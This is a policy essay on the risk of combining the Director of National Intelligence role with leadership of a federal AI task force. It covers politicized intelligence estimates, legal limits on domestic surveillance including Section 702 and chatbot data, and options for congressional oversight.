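At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, Clayton promised to deliver intelligence in a "timely, objective, and independent manner" (Frudd, *Takeaways from DNI nominee’s confirmation hearing*, 2026). The promise closely follows the National Security Act, which already requires this of the DNI. *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (IANS, 2026) reports that he also wanted the agencies to focus more on AI and China's economic challenge.

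He soon began to argue for a policy, rejecting a pause in developing more advanced models on 30 September, four days before Trump announced the task force. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that it would be unwise to back away while other countries carried on. He compared AI to aviation, which the government had promoted and made safer at the same time. A few days later he said not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries", according to Khaleej Times.

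This is a serious argument. If China will build a dangerous model anyway, an American pause might only mean that China has it first. But the argument depends on how far behind China is, and Clayton's agencies make that estimate.

In November he told CNN that the United States was "leading by so much" that other countries were desperate for its technology, Cybernews reported. A country can have a large lead and still fear losing it, so he wasn't necessarily contradicting himself. But a large lead is the best reason to think the country could slow down without falling behind.

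Clayton sometimes refuses to discuss policy. On 22 November he declined to judge the Commerce Department's record on chip exports because he didn't want to be drawn into the administration's internal debates, according to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*. But in another interview that day, he said the country should lead construction of AI infrastructure worldwide and keep "the most exquisite capabilities" for itself. A DNI who only supplied facts would have avoided both subjects.

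### The argument against combining the jobs

The argument against Clayton's double role has four steps:

1. People judge a policy leader by whether the policy succeeds.
2. The DNI influences analysts' careers and decides what they should study.
3. Some honest estimates would weaken the case for the policy.
4. Analysts will therefore soften those estimates, or nobody will ask for them.

Clayton's reputation now depends on AI policy as well as on the accuracy of his intelligence. If he tells Trump that China is two years behind and a Chinese company releases an equally good model in March, everyone will know he was wrong. A mistake in the other direction is much harder to detect. If he says China is three months behind and it still hasn't caught up a year later, he can credit the policy. It is therefore safer for him to exaggerate the threat than to play it down.

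He has only partial control over analysts. He can remove senior people on his own staff and set priorities for all the agencies, but most analysts work outside his staff. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) argues that this protects against politicization, because at least two groups of analysts study any important issue and they answer to different cabinet secretaries. State Department analysts who disagree with Clayton about China don't need his approval to be promoted. The protection is weaker when the president has made his wishes clear, since all those secretaries work for him.

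Some estimates could also weaken the policy. For example, evidence of a long Chinese delay would help people who want to slow down. Even if all this is true, estimates won't necessarily be softened, because analysts may resist and an honest director may protect them. Showing that estimates would be softened therefore requires evidence from intelligence chiefs and their analysts.

### Casey's mixed record

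William Casey, who ran the CIA and the intelligence community under President Reagan, is the closest precedent for an intelligence chief with his own policy. He sat in the cabinet and acted on strong views about the Soviet Union. In 1985 a disputed CIA estimate of Soviet influence in Iran encouraged Reagan to secretly sell weapons to the Iranian government. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that George Shultz, then secretary of state, later accused Casey of having "cooked" the intelligence to support his own policy. Robert Gates, who had approved the estimate, admitted that parts of it were wrong but said the mistakes were honest.

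More accusations followed in 1991, when Gates was nominated to lead the CIA. Two former analysts said he had blocked reports that challenged the hard line on Moscow and promoted poor work that supported it. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* cites a paper that blamed the Soviet Union for the 1981 attempt to kill the Pope. Gates denied the charges. But Harold Ford, a senior analyst who was on good terms with him, opposed his nomination over politicization, according to The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*.

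Ford also gave evidence that analysts had resisted Casey. He testified that a 1981 estimate had annoyed Casey by finding no proof that Moscow was masterminding terrorism around the world. The Nation describes other unwelcome findings from those years, including that Soviet missiles were less accurate than the agencies had thought and that Soviet military spending was levelling off.

Casey's years therefore support a modest version of the argument. An intelligence chief with a policy to defend didn't always get the answer he wanted, but he may have got it on Iran, where the president was about to act.

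### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as the Bush administration prepared for war with Iraq, Democratic senators asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

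The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached the same conclusion in March 2005, after analysts said that politics had never made them alter a judgement. Both inquiries mainly blamed poor intelligence collection and analysis. Analysts had assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons and had trusted sources who told them so, including an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story about mobile germ laboratories.

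These findings do not rule out indirect pressure. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and it said analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. Three Democrats on the Senate committee cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had said the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years.

Much of that hammering concerned Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda. In January 2003, a CIA training centre published Davis's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003) in response to press reports about the dispute. The CIA's analysts mostly kept to their cautious view of those links, but they were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, where officials already liked the answer and so had little reason to push. Rovner argues that the approach of war still influenced the analysts, and their earlier weapons estimates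 had been more cautious. But they had also received new information since then, much of it false, so it's difficult to say how much of the change was due to politics.

There is better evidence that leaders failed to ask questions. The administration hadn't requested the weapons estimate. Paul Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration had gone to war without asking for a broad assessment of any aspect of Iraq. If nobody orders a paper, analysts have nothing to soften, and an inquiry into pressure on them may not notice that the paper is missing.

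The public version of the estimate was also misleading. In the secret version, the State Department's analysts had said the evidence for a revived nuclear programme was inadequate. The Energy Department's specialists had concluded that some aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, while other agencies considered them parts for enriching uranium. The version published that October left out the State Department's objection and said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes.

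George Tenet, who headed the agencies at the time, didn't lead Iraq policy, but separating the two jobs was not enough to produce a good estimate.

### The Venezuela assessment, 2025

In March 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport people his administration accused of belonging to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the DNI, judged that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts dissented in part because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate.

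The *New York Times* later reported that, in emails from the days before the assessment was finished, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, had asked for rewriting so that the document "is not used against the DNI or POTUS". The council kept its main conclusion. On 5 May a press-freedom group published the assessment, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. About a week later Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

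Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and officials accused Collins and Langan-Riekhof of opposing Trump. They published no evidence that either had distorted an assessment. The timing and the emails are strong evidence that the paper was connected to the two losing their jobs, but they don't prove it was the reason, because a new director may want her own senior staff. Any analyst with an unwelcome draft would have noticed what happened to them.

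The professional rules protected the text of the assessment but not the people responsible for it. That lack of protection could affect later assessments more than the disputed one, because other analysts may become more cautious before anyone asks them to rewrite anything.

Gabbard did not lead deportation policy, so her case also shows that a DNI can come under pressure without holding two jobs. Clayton would face the same pressure from the president and would also have his own policy to defend. His confirmation hearing was a small test of how he handles a fact that Trump dislikes. WTOP News' *Trump's intelligence nominee Jay Clayton clashes with Democrats over 2020 election* (2026) reports that he repeatedly said the 2020 election had been "certified" for Joe Biden but would not say outright that Biden had won. He also declined to say whether Gabbard should have visited a Georgia election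 office during an FBI search. This is weak evidence about how he would treat estimates, because nominees have to keep the president's support until the Senate votes, although a serving DNI needs that support too.

### Are the existing protections enough?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 bars analysts from shaping assessments to promote a policy and requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and explain changes from earlier judgements. These rules make crude changes to an assessment harder to hide. If analysts wrote in October that China was a year behind and in December that it was three months behind, they would have to say what they had learned. But the rules can't make Clayton request a paper, and an analyst would have to complain to an ombudsman who works in Clayton's office.

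Dissents are useful because they show a president that the experts disagree. The State Department's analysts were closer to the truth about Iraq's nuclear programme than the majority, and anyone who read their dissent in 2002 knew there was a problem with the majority's view. But a dissent helps only the people who read it, and the public can't read it until someone releases it.

Congress can demand the estimates behind a policy, and the Iraq estimate was written because senators asked for it. Access to estimates doesn't always give members the facts they want. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* reports that when Clayton made that acknowledgment in November, the Democratic congressman Jim Himes complained that "we haven't even begun to get the facts we need here". Himes wasn't accusing Clayton of withholding an estimate, and the criminal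 investigation may explain much of the silence.

Clayton's defenders can also reply that any coordinator would have interests. A commerce secretary wants exports, and a special adviser from the technology industry has friends in it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had as much reason as Clayton to make the race sound close. In January 2026 he told a House subcommittee that America's comfortable lead of 2020 had begun to narrow significantly by 2024. The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* reports that he used this to urge Congress to act faster.

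If Kratsios coordinated AI policy and exaggerated China's progress, the DNI could tell Trump so. When Clayton, the DNI, coordinates it, an official who wants to correct him has to contradict the president's principal intelligence adviser about intelligence. Congress avoided this problem in foreign investment screening by giving the DNI no policy role.

The science council's risk study is less independent than it could be. The council can consult Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, and Clayton doesn't control what they say about AI's risks. But Sacks, who leads the study, also advises on the same policy. Academics also can't see what the NSA has intercepted from Chinese laboratories.

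### If China were two years behind, or three months

Public estimates put the best open Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026). Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in the same article that the true gap could be smaller or larger, because China has models it doesn't release. Secret intelligence could therefore change these estimates considerably.

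Suppose that in January 2027 a source in a leading Chinese laboratory gives the CIA its internal test results. The laboratory's recent models depend heavily on answers copied from American ones, and its engineers think they would need two years to match the best American model on their own. Reyes, an analyst who works for Clayton, drafts an estimate based on this.

The finding would weaken the argument Clayton made on television. If the United States paused for six months, it would still be at least 18 months ahead. The lead might even stay the same, because a laboratory that depends on copying would have nothing new to copy. Clayton could still oppose a pause on other grounds, for example that the source might be wrong or that American hospitals would benefit from better models. But he couldn't easily say that a short pause would give China the lead.

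He asks Reyes whether China might have planted the source, and he would be negligent not to. Reyes spends six weeks checking. By then the task force has sent Trump its report, due on 12 February, without the estimate. Nobody has told Reyes to change a word, but her colleagues have learned that a paper suggesting a large American lead takes six weeks longer than others.

Now suppose instead that intercepts show a Chinese military laboratory has an unreleased model only three months behind. If the United States paused alone for six months and China kept going at the same speed, China would finish three months ahead. Reyes's paper goes to the president the next morning, and she is soon briefing the cabinet. Few people ask whether the laboratory's director was exaggerating to his own superiors.

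Clayton may have acted honestly each time, but the difference in scrutiny creates a bias that can be large. Suppose seven equally good papers put the gap at 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 months, an average of 12. If the three longest estimates are still under review when the president decides, the four he has read average 7.5 months.

The three-month finding could also get Reyes into trouble. It would make Clayton's remark about "leading by so much" look foolish and embarrass the Commerce Department, which had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. It wouldn't necessarily favour a faster race, because if neither country can get far ahead, a joint limit may be more attractive than a contest in which both cut short their safety tests. An administration that wanted to boast about its lead might therefore give this paper the longer review, and the president would then learn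 of a real danger late.

If someone else coordinated AI policy, Clayton would have less reason to treat the two papers differently. He could deliver either one, and the coordinator would have to decide what to do about it. Gabbard's case suggests he might still hesitate if he knew which answer Trump wanted.

The double role causes a problem even if Clayton handles both papers perfectly. Senators who hear that China is three months behind will wonder whether he is giving them a fact or making his case. In 1992 Gates, by then the CIA's director, told the agency's staff that even the perception of a tainted search for truth "deeply troubles us" (*Guarding Against Politicization*).

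### Safeguards that outsiders could check

Congress could require an estimate of foreign AI progress every six months, whether or not officials asked for one. The public would know if one was late. A fixed date would also stop a long review from keeping an inconvenient estimate from the president until after a decision. If Reyes was still checking her source on the due date, the estimate would have to say so.

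An unclassified summary could give the gap as a range of months, with a likelihood, and include whether any agency disagreed and why. Outside groups such as Epoch AI could compare it with their own figures, and anyone could check its accuracy when the next Chinese models came out. The agencies would have to leave out details that might expose a source, but a range such as "three to nine months" reveals much less than the evidence behind it, and Clayton has already described the lead on television.

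Someone other than Clayton should approve these estimates. He could delegate approval to the head of the National Intelligence Council in a published order, promise not to edit the text, and let that official brief the president without him. Outsiders couldn't see whether he kept the promise, but the council's head could testify about it under oath to the intelligence committees. Gabbard dismissed the council's head in 2025 without publishing evidence of misconduct, and the order would do little good if Clayton could do the same. A law could require the DNI to give Congress written reasons and supporting evidence before removing the council's head, and to announce the removal publicly.

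ODNI could also record how long each AI estimate spent in review and how many times a senior official returned it. The committees could see the full record, and the public could see the average review time, separately for estimates that found a wider gap than the previous one and for those that found a narrower gap. A large and lasting difference would give Congress a good reason to ask Reyes what had happened to her paper, though it wouldn't prove politicization, because surprising findings deserve more checking.

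## Legal limits, secrecy and oversight

Much of Clayton's new job involves dealing with American companies and citizens, but democracies usually keep their intelligence agencies out of domestic affairs. Spies work in secret and break other countries' laws, and a government could use the same methods on its critics at home. People who don't know an agency is watching them can't complain or go to court.

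### The CIA's ban on police work

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, some members feared that it might become an American Gestapo. Congress gave the agency "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". The Rockefeller Commission quoted this phrase in 1975 when it investigated the agency's spying on Americans. Nearly the same words are still in 50 U.S.C. 3036(d)(1), which Justia's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* (2020) reproduces.

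The ban didn't prevent Operation CHAOS. In 1967 CIA officers began looking for foreign influence on protests against the Vietnam War. Over about six years they compiled files on 7,200 American citizens and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organisations. They found little foreign influence, according to the chapter on CHAOS in the Rockefeller Commission's full report, now in the Ford Library. The commission's *Legal Analysis* concluded that all the CIA's functions must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. That requirement may not be enough to prevent domestic surveillance, since CHAOS also began with a question about foreign influence.

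After Clayton's confirmation hearing in July 2026, Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, asked him whether foreign adversaries were probably campaigning against the building of AI data centres in the United States, and wanted the agencies to monitor "agents of foreign propaganda". In the committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Clayton answered that he didn't know of any intelligence on the subject but agreed to the monitoring. Chinese propaganda is a proper target for American intelligence. But most people who oppose a data centre near their homes have their own reasons, such as noise and electricity bills, and some may belong to the consumer groups that Clayton's task force is supposed to consult.

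The ban covers only the CIA. The FBI, which is partly an intelligence agency, can arrest people.

### Information about Americans

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, contains the main rules for all the agencies. It protects "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, groups made up mostly of them, and companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government controls them. Anthropic and a typical American church are therefore both US persons.

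Under Executive Order 12333, as published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, an agency may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general. The procedures allow ten kinds of information, including public information, information collected with the person's consent, and foreign intelligence. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The CIA may conduct electronic surveillance inside the country only for training, testing and countermeasures. No agency may use covert action to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

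Clayton's own staff have less freedom than the CIA or the NSA, because ODNI may collect information only openly or from public sources.

A later order, President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), is relevant to a task force whose purpose is to keep America ahead. It barred intercepting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The NSA could therefore intercept a Chinese laboratory's training method to judge how dangerous its next model will be, but not to help Google compete. Both orders are weaker protection than the CIA's ban because a president can rewrite them without asking Congress.

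Two offices are supposed to watch over privacy. ODNI has a Civil Liberties Protection Officer, but the DNI appoints that person and receives the reports. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is outside the intelligence agencies. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few to make formal decisions, though its staff still published a report in April 2026. The privacy group EPIC's page *Executive Order 12333* quotes the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood asking how it would be discovered if the agencies deviated from their own rules.

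### When the DNI meets a church

These rules do not prohibit Clayton from meeting consumer groups, religious organisations or AI companies, provided he does so openly. It is less clear what his staff may do with what they hear.

| What ODNI staff might do | Position under the published rules |
|---|---|
| Hide a recorder in a consumer group's office | Forbidden, because ODNI may collect only openly or from public sources |
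| Take notes on what a pastor says about himself | Allowed with his consent, under approved procedures |
| Keep what he says about a named churchgoer | Allowed only if another category covers it, such as a possible crime |
| Use an AI company's account of an accident to decide what to spy on abroad | No specific ban |
| Keep the list of people at the meeting secret | Probably allowed |

The pastor can agree to share his own opinions, but a churchgoer he talks about hasn't agreed to anything. If he mentions that she used a chatbot to write false insurance claims, the order lets the staff keep that as information they came across by chance, and they could pass it to the FBI. A group that came to talk about children and chatbots might not expect this.

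The best precedent on meeting records is the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney led in 2001. It consulted energy companies, and campaign groups sued to find out who had taken part. Federal law requires many advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings and publish minutes. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that this law didn't apply to Cheney's task force, because the outsiders had no vote or veto. By that test, Sacks and Rice could attend the Super Intelligence Force without its having to open its meetings. Campaigners obtained thousands of pages about Cheney's group by asking departments for their copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Requests for records of Clayton's meetings might likewise have a better chance at the FTC than at the White House.

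The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what AI companies can volunteer to the government. It generally forbids online services to give the government the contents of customers' messages without a legal demand, except in cases such as emergencies or when the customer consents. Courts haven't settled how far the Act protects conversations with an AI. A careful company would remove customers' words from an accident report before sending it to the force.

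### How Section 702 works

The government can also compel companies to provide information. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. Once a year, a court that meets in secret reviews these certifications and the rules for handling the data. Analysts then choose targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad, and the government directs companies such as email providers to hand over the targets' messages. A company can challenge a directive in the same court.

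The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year in this way. The government claims that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

When an American writes to a target, the message enters the database too. The FBI can search for that American by name or email address without a warrant. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary in favour of requiring warrants, cites a 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had looked up people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

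### The lapse in June 2026

Congress let the law expire on 12 June 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it for three years, but the Senate refused on 5 June to take up the bill. The House then rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats wouldn't support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement.

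Collection continued because the court had approved another year of it on 17 March, and the law lets an approval run its full term. Companies must therefore comply until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He wanted a renewal soon so that internet companies wouldn't start refusing to comply. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, disputes that deadline, arguing that an application for a new approval extends the old one until the court rules.

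The court's March ruling is still secret. *Wired* reported that the judge objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that eight days after the ruling, officials issued a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance in its searches for Americans. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a rate of 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that analysts didn't log the filtered searches as searches. If so, the percentages leave out the practice the judge objected to.

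The DNI and the attorney general had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary. Baratta (2026) noted in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that nothing had appeared. Clayton inherited the ruling from Tulsi Gabbard and Pulte, but the Senate had confirmed him as DNI on 28 July, almost seven weeks before the deadline, so he shared responsibility with the attorney general for missing it.

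### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies store many of their users' conversations with chatbots, including ones about illnesses, debts and marriages. Section 702 applies to companies that store or process customers' data, and in 2024 Congress extended it to many others with access to communications equipment, so it probably covers AI companies. If an Iranian official used an American chatbot in Tehran, the US government could seek his conversations. No public document appears to show that an AI company has received a Section 702 directive, but directives are secret, so the lack of documents is weak evidence that none has.

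An American who talks only to a chatbot is less likely to have her words collected under Section 702 than one who emails foreigners. The government can't target her under Section 702, and her chatbot conversation isn't in a foreigner's account. Her words could still be collected if a targeted Iranian official pasted her email into his chatbot, or if his AI agent wrote to her and she replied.

For most Americans, ordinary legal demands are the more realistic worry. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child-abuse investigation. A warrant at least requires a judge to find good reason for the search. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people keep a right to privacy in their phone's location data even when an app provider holds it. The same reasoning could also protect chatbot conversations, though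 the case didn't decide that. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Clayton agreed that the ruling applies to intelligence agencies. He didn't say whether it limits their purchases of Americans' data from brokers, but promised to look into it.

On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups warned Congress that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. AI can surely make such analysis cheaper and easier, since a language model can read a million messages faster than any team of analysts. But the past abuses the groups list don't prove that an agency has used a language model on Americans' private messages.

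Clayton's two jobs still give AI companies a reason to be careful. When Section 702 is in force, he and the attorney general can order a company to hand over foreign customers' conversations. He may also want that company to be candid with him as chairman of the task force.

### Who can check the task force

Title V of the U.S. *National Security Act of 1947* requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The committees can therefore demand the estimates that Clayton uses. But a meeting with a consumer group is probably not an intelligence activity, so he may have no automatic duty to tell the committees about it.

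The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House science committee know the most about AI policy outside intelligence. The first deals with the FTC, consumer protection and power companies, and the second deals with NIST and therefore CAISI. Both usually meet in public, and few of their staff are cleared to read intercepted communications.

Suppose the force recommends that power companies stop using Chinese open models, partly because the NSA has intercepted a message about a hidden flaw. Replacing the models would cost $2 billion, which customers would pay through their bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee can question the cost but may not be able to see the intercept. The intelligence committees can read the intercept, but they have little expertise in electricity prices and would discuss it in closed session. Each side could find the part it reviewed reasonable, though nobody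 would have publicly weighed the cost against the intelligence.

Inspectors general have a similar problem. In written answers before his hearing (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026), Clayton described the intelligence community's inspector general as covering programmes within the DNI's "responsibility and authority". He chairs the force under a White House charter, so he could argue that it is not one of them. The inspectors general at the defence department and the FTC can examine what their own officials do for the force, but none of them clearly has authority over all of it.

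Courts can provide the least oversight. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing couldn't show that the government had collected their messages. The force only makes recommendations and requests, so someone who objects to it would struggle even to identify a decision to challenge.

The choice of Clayton has one advantage for Congress. Presidents often refuse to let White House advisers testify, but a DNI regularly appears before committees. Clayton promised to attend the Senate committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats.

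### What members of Congress have asked for

The most specific written demand to Clayton since October came on the 26th of that month, when the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff asked him and the attorney general for the March surveillance ruling and, by 6 November, an explanation that named the officials responsible for the delay. The ruling was still secret in late November.

The midterm elections changed the politics of Section 702. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, wants Republicans to renew the law before then because he expects a Democratic Congress to write a "very different" one. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, thinks it can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The 27 groups oppose that approach because members who wanted a separate vote on warrants would have to reject the whole bill. Banner and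 Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that Himes has also promised "aggressive" oversight, including of defence contractors' donations to Trump's construction projects.

Members have shown less interest in how the task force works. Several Democrats criticised it when Trump announced it, but no committee appears to have publicly asked for its charter or a list of its meetings.

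In May 2026 the Senate intelligence committee approved a bill to ensure that Congress and the relevant officials promptly receive the agencies' analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI. Clayton promised to work with the committee to give Congress and those officials the best possible intelligence on the subject. The bill would help Congress check his claims about China, but not his dealings with American companies.

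### Possible remedies

Publishing a version of the task force's report would be the quickest remedy. Most of its subjects, which include civil liberties and the effects of regulation, need no secrecy, and the intelligence agencies already publish an annual threat assessment. Energy and Commerce could then see what the task force wants power companies to do and ask what it would cost. The White House could leave out anything that embarrassed it, and readers might expect this because the testing framework is still unpublished. The report would be more useful if it stated which recommendations depended on secret intelligence, so that members with access could check them.

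Trump could also have a civilian deputy meet the public. Scott Kupor is an obvious candidate, because he is already a vice chair and his personnel office does not gather intelligence or sue AI companies. He could keep the notes from the meetings in his own agency and answer questions about them at open hearings. A pastor would probably speak more freely to him than to the head of the intelligence community. But Clayton, as chairman, could still ask for the notes, so this would work only with a written rule that kept them out of intelligence files.

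Congress could make that rule binding by statute, require a public list of meetings, and give one inspector general authority over the whole force. Such a law would bind the next president too, but it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The force's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets, so a law would almost certainly come too late to affect it and would matter mainly if Trump made the force permanent.

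Congress can share oversight work among its committees without Trump's agreement. The intelligence committee and Energy and Commerce could question Clayton together, in a closed session about the intercept and an open one about electricity bills. Sharing the power to write laws as well would be riskier. In December 2023 the House intelligence and judiciary committees produced rival bills to renew Section 702, and the Speaker withdrew both before a vote. Joint hearings avoid that problem because the committees don't have to agree on a bill.

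Joint hearings are therefore the best place to start. The new majority could hold one in January, before the report is due, and ask for a public version and the list of meetings. If Clayton refused, the committees could issue subpoenas, although a dispute over them could easily outlast the task force.
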